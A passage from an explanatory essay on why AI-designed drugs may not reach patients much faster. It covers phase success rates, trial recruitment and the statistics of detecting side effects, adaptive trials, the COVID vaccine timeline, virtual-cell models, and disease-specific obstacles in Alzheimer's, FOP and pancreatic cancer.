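|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry average | 52.0% | 28.9% | 57.8% | 90.6% | 7.9% |
| Better molecules | 85% | 28.9% | 57.8% | 90.6% | 12.9% |
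| No failures in phase 1 | 100% | 28.9% | 57.8% | 90.6% | 15.1% |
| Phase 2 success doubled | 52.0% | 57.8% | 57.8% | 90.6% | 15.7% |
| Better molecules and phase 2 success doubled | 85% | 57.8% | 57.8% | 90.6% | 25.7% |

Doubling the success rate in phase 2 would help more than eliminating failures in phase 1. Better molecules alone would raise the approval rate to about 13%, close to the 12% that Narasimhan of Novartis hopes for. To raise it much further, companies have to choose better targets.

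Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase 1 to approval if human genetics linked their target to the disease. AI could help researchers find more of these links in the DNA and medical records of millions of people, which would contribute more than faster chemistry. Researchers still won't know whether a new target is right until patients have taken a drug that acts on it.

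### Why trials take years

In rentosertib's phase 3 trial, finding the patients will take longer than treating each one. Each patient takes the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, but the trial will last more than three years. If the last patient starts by the end of 2028, the 47 hospitals have about 27 months to enrol 320 people, or one patient per hospital every four months.

Recruitment is also slowing the rest of the industry. Roland reports that in 2025 the path from first trial to market was as long as at any time in the past decade, partly because trials took longer to enrol patients and partly because companies waited longer between trials. AI can search medical records for suitable patients and draft the paperwork that takes up some of the time between trials, but so far this hasn't been enough to reverse the trend.

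Rare harms need large numbers. If a drug seriously harms one person in *N*, the chance that a trial of *n* people includes at least one case is about

1 − e^(−*n*/*N*)

Researchers need to test a drug on about 3*N* people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one in *N*. A trial programme with 3,000 patients, roughly the size of zasocitinib's, would probably include a case of a side effect that affects one in 1,000 people, but has only a 26% chance of including one if the side effect affects one in 10,000. Detecting rare side effects takes just as many people when the drug is highly effective. Regulators can accept more uncertainty about a drug for a deadly cancer than about one for a skin disease.

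When a disease progresses slowly, following the patients is the longest part of a trial. In 2014 researchers began testing whether the drug solanezumab could protect older people who had signs of Alzheimer's in their brains but no symptoms yet. They scanned nearly 4,500 people to find 1,169 participants, then treated them for four and a half years. In 2023, nine years after the trial started, they reported that the drug hadn't worked.

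### Ways to make them shorter

Measuring an early sign of disease saves years only if a drug's effect on that sign predicts its effect on the final outcome, and it doesn't always. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, reasonably assuming that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer deaths. When a trial compared two of these drugs with placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on placebo. AI may find better early signs, but researchers will still have to follow patients to the final outcome at least once to prove that a sign works for a new kind of drug.

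Adaptive trials also save time because researchers set rules in advance for dropping treatments that fail and adding new ones, so they don't have to organise a fresh trial each time. RECOVERY enrolled its first patient in March 2020, and by mid-June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Treatments in such trials can share one comparison group, so testing five drugs with 200 patients in each group takes 1,200 people instead of the 2,000 needed for five separate trials.

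RECOVERY was quick partly because it measured deaths within 28 days. Researchers can't adapt a trial until results come in, so adaptive designs save less time in a disease that takes five years to show any change.

Companies can also recruit at more hospitals or run trials at the same time. Ten times as many hospitals could in principle recruit rentosertib's patients in under three months, although each patient would still need a year of treatment. This works for common diseases, but trials for rare ones may run out of patients to recruit, and many more AI-designed drugs would make that shortage worse.

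Regulators have started to speed up approval. In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers for some companies, promising them a decision in one or two months instead of ten to twelve. That saves less than a year on a 12-year path. In early 2026 its leaders said they would normally require one main trial before approval instead of two. This reduces the number of patients and the money needed, but often saves little time, because companies tend to run the two trials in parallel, as Takeda did.

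China allows some drugs, including Mprosevir, to reach patients on condition that the company completes further studies. In April 2026 China's drug regulator revised the procedure to supervise such approvals more closely. Mprosevir's history shows that trials aren't always the slowest step. Its phase 3 trial enrolled 1,350 people and gathered its main data between 14 June and 21 August 2023, according to Biotech Hunter's *Phase III Clinical Study Evaluating the Efficacy and Safety of WPV01*, but the drug wasn't approved until more than two years later.

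### The fastest case

COVID-19 vaccines were authorised less than 11 months after the virus's genome was published. Scientists released the genome on 11 January 2020, and within two days Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on a vaccine design. Moderna's first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. Pfizer and BioNTech began a large trial of their own vaccine in July, announced its success in November and won authorisation in Britain on 2 December.

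Choosing the design took two of those 326 days, so choosing it instantly would have saved at most two days. Manufacturing, testing and review took the rest.

Several things made the speed possible. Researchers already knew which viral protein to use, and had learned from a related virus, MERS, how to hold it in the right shape. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Companies overlapped trial stages they would normally run one after another, and regulators reviewed data as it came in.

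The pandemic also helped the trial collect cases quickly. Pfizer's trial had more than 43,000 participants, and its main result rested on 170 people who caught COVID-19: 162 who had received placebo and eight who had received the vaccine. Those numbers give an efficacy of about 95%. If the virus had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed about ten times as many people or ten times as long to collect as many cases.

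Money and urgency can shorten a trial when the target is known and the outcome comes quickly. They haven't produced an HIV vaccine, even though scientists have had the virus's genome since 1985. HIV mutates quickly and hides inside human cells. Almost nobody clears it naturally, so vaccine designers have no successful immune response to copy.

The large trials also did not reveal every harm. The AstraZeneca vaccine causes a dangerous clotting disorder in very roughly one in 50,000 to 100,000 people, and doctors discovered this only after millions had received it.

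### Simulated patients and virtual cells

If a computer could predict how a drug would affect people, companies could avoid many failed trials. According to City News Service, Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computer models of molecules, told an audience in Shanghai that good models exist for atoms and proteins, but "we don't have good computer models for patients".

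A virtual cell is a model that predicts how a cell will respond to a change, such as a drug or an altered gene. In 2025 Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested seven deep-learning models on experiments in which researchers had switched on pairs of genes in leukaemia cells. None of the models beat a very simple rule that adds together the effects of switching on each gene alone. That rule can't represent interactions between genes, which a virtual cell would need to predict, so these models were still far from being virtual cells. They are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

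Simulated patients already work for one narrow purpose. In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulation of people with type 1 diabetes as a replacement for animal tests of programs that control insulin pumps. Blood sugar depends largely on a few things that doctors can measure, such as food and insulin, and they had decades of data. Companies still had to try the pumps on people.

Another kind of simulation reduces the number of patients a trial needs. Software predicts how each participant would have fared without the new drug, and researchers use the prediction to remove some of the natural variation between people. If the predictions have a correlation of *r* with what actually happens, then

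patients needed = (1 − *r*²) × the usual number

If a model's predictions of how patients' disease will progress have a correlation of 0.5 with their actual outcomes, a clinical trial can enroll a quarter fewer patients. At 0.7, it can enroll about half as many. European regulators endorsed a version of this method in 2022. It needs only records of how the disease normally progresses, which hospitals have, whereas predicting the effect of a new drug on a new target requires data that don't exist yet.

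### Stronger drugs and unknown biology

The best argument for optimism doesn't depend on simulation or looser rules. The statistics support Amodei's point that strong drugs need much smaller trials. Suppose a trial compares death rates in two equal groups, and *h* is the death rate with the new drug divided by the rate with the old one. To have a 90% chance of detecting the difference by the usual standard, researchers need to observe about

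42 / (ln *h*)² deaths

| Reduction in the risk of death | Deaths needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 844 |
| 40% | 161 |
| 60% | 50 |

A trial of a drug three times as effective therefore needs only about a seventeenth as many deaths to show that the drug works. In June 2026, researchers reported that daraxonrasib, a new pill for advanced pancreatic cancer, had cut the risk of death by 60% compared with chemotherapy, according to Medable, a company that sells trial software. The trial had begun less than two years earlier. If AI produced many drugs this strong, trials would become shorter without lowering the standard of proof.

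Few drugs are this strong, because researchers rarely know of a target that matters so much. This is the sceptics' best argument, and Alzheimer's is their best example. The brains of people with the disease contain clumps of a protein called amyloid, and for 30 years the leading theory was that these clumps cause the damage. Companies made drugs that clear most of the amyloid. In a trial of 1,795 patients, one of them, lecanemab, slowed decline by 27% over 18 months. Amyloid clearly matters, but removing it doesn't stop the disease, at least once symptoms have begun.

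Existing data can also mislead researchers. Medical records suggested that people who took semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug, were less likely to develop dementia. In November 2025 the drug's maker, Novo Nordisk, announced the results of two trials with more than 3,800 Alzheimer's patients. Some biological signs of the disease improved, but patients who took semaglutide declined as fast as those on placebo. An AI that had read every record before the trials might well have recommended the drug for Alzheimer's.

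Optimists can reply that a better AI would notice what people have missed, perhaps a cause that nobody has considered. That is possible, and researchers already have a huge amount of data on Alzheimer's. People disagree about whether those data contain the answer or whether researchers must collect new data from living brains over many years, and nobody can settle this in advance. Even if a theory of Alzheimer's were correct, a drug based on it would still have to pass a trial, though it might pass quickly.

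### Four diseases, four clocks

| | Is the cause known? | How soon can a trial show benefit? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| An infection (COVID-19) | Yes, a virus | Weeks to months | The virus changes, and new ones appear |
| A single-gene disorder (FOP) | Yes, one faulty gene | Months to a few years | Few patients, and tissues that are hard to reach |
| A cancer (pancreatic) | Partly | One to several years | Tumours become resistant |
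| Alzheimer's | Disputed | About 18 months for slowing it, much longer for prevention | Choosing what to target, and when |

Knowing a disease's cause doesn't guarantee a quick treatment. In fibrodysplasia ossificans progressiva (FOP), muscle gradually turns to bone. Scientists found the faulty gene in 2006, but it took 20 years to get an approved drug that blocks the overactive protein the gene makes. The FDA approved that drug, zilurgisertib, in September 2026, according to the news list in HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). Patients have to keep taking it. Doctors know of only about a thousand people with FOP, so companies can't test many drugs against it at once.

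A treatment for another genetic disease took only months to develop. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, whose liver couldn't clear ammonia from his blood, with a gene editor that scientists had designed for his mutation. He received the first dose when he was about six months old. He improved, but it will take years to learn how complete and lasting the repair is. FOP would be harder to treat this way because it affects tissue all over the body, whereas the liver is the easiest organ to reach because it naturally takes up the fatty particles that carry the editor.

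The FDA has since proposed a way to approve such custom treatments without requiring a large trial for every mutation. Progress on inherited liver diseases could then jump within a few years, especially if AI can design and check each editor. Treating diseases of the brain or muscle would first require a better way to deliver the treatment.

Cancer falls between these cases. More than 90% of pancreatic cancers have a mutation in the same gene, KRAS, which scientists first linked to human cancer in 1982. Chemists then failed for three decades to make a drug that would stick to its protein, and better molecular design might have solved that problem much sooner. But daraxonrasib isn't a cure. If a patient's risk of death stays constant, cutting it by 60% makes typical survival 2.5 times as long. Someone who would have lived for six months on chemotherapy might live for 15. To cure the disease,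 doctors would have to kill every tumour cell before any became resistant, and they would need years to confirm that they had.

An Alzheimer's drug could be tested faster than the disease's history suggests if it cut the risk of dementia immediately. Suppose a trial enrolled 5,000 older people who have a 1% chance of developing dementia each year, and gave half of them a drug that immediately cut that risk by 60%. By the formula above, the trial needs about 50 cases, which would occur within 17 months. But amyloid starts to build up 15 to 20 years before symptoms, so the people who fall ill in those 17 months probably already have extensive damage. A drug that prevents new damage would mostly help people who were due to fall ill much later.

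New blood tests can find suitable volunteers faster than brain scans can, which would save some of the time that the solanezumab researchers spent recruiting. But a prevention trial that started in January 2027 and followed their schedule would report results in 2036, about a year after Hassabis's ten-year timeline for curing all diseases ends. A trial of a pill for a common infection that started the same day could report results by spring 2027.
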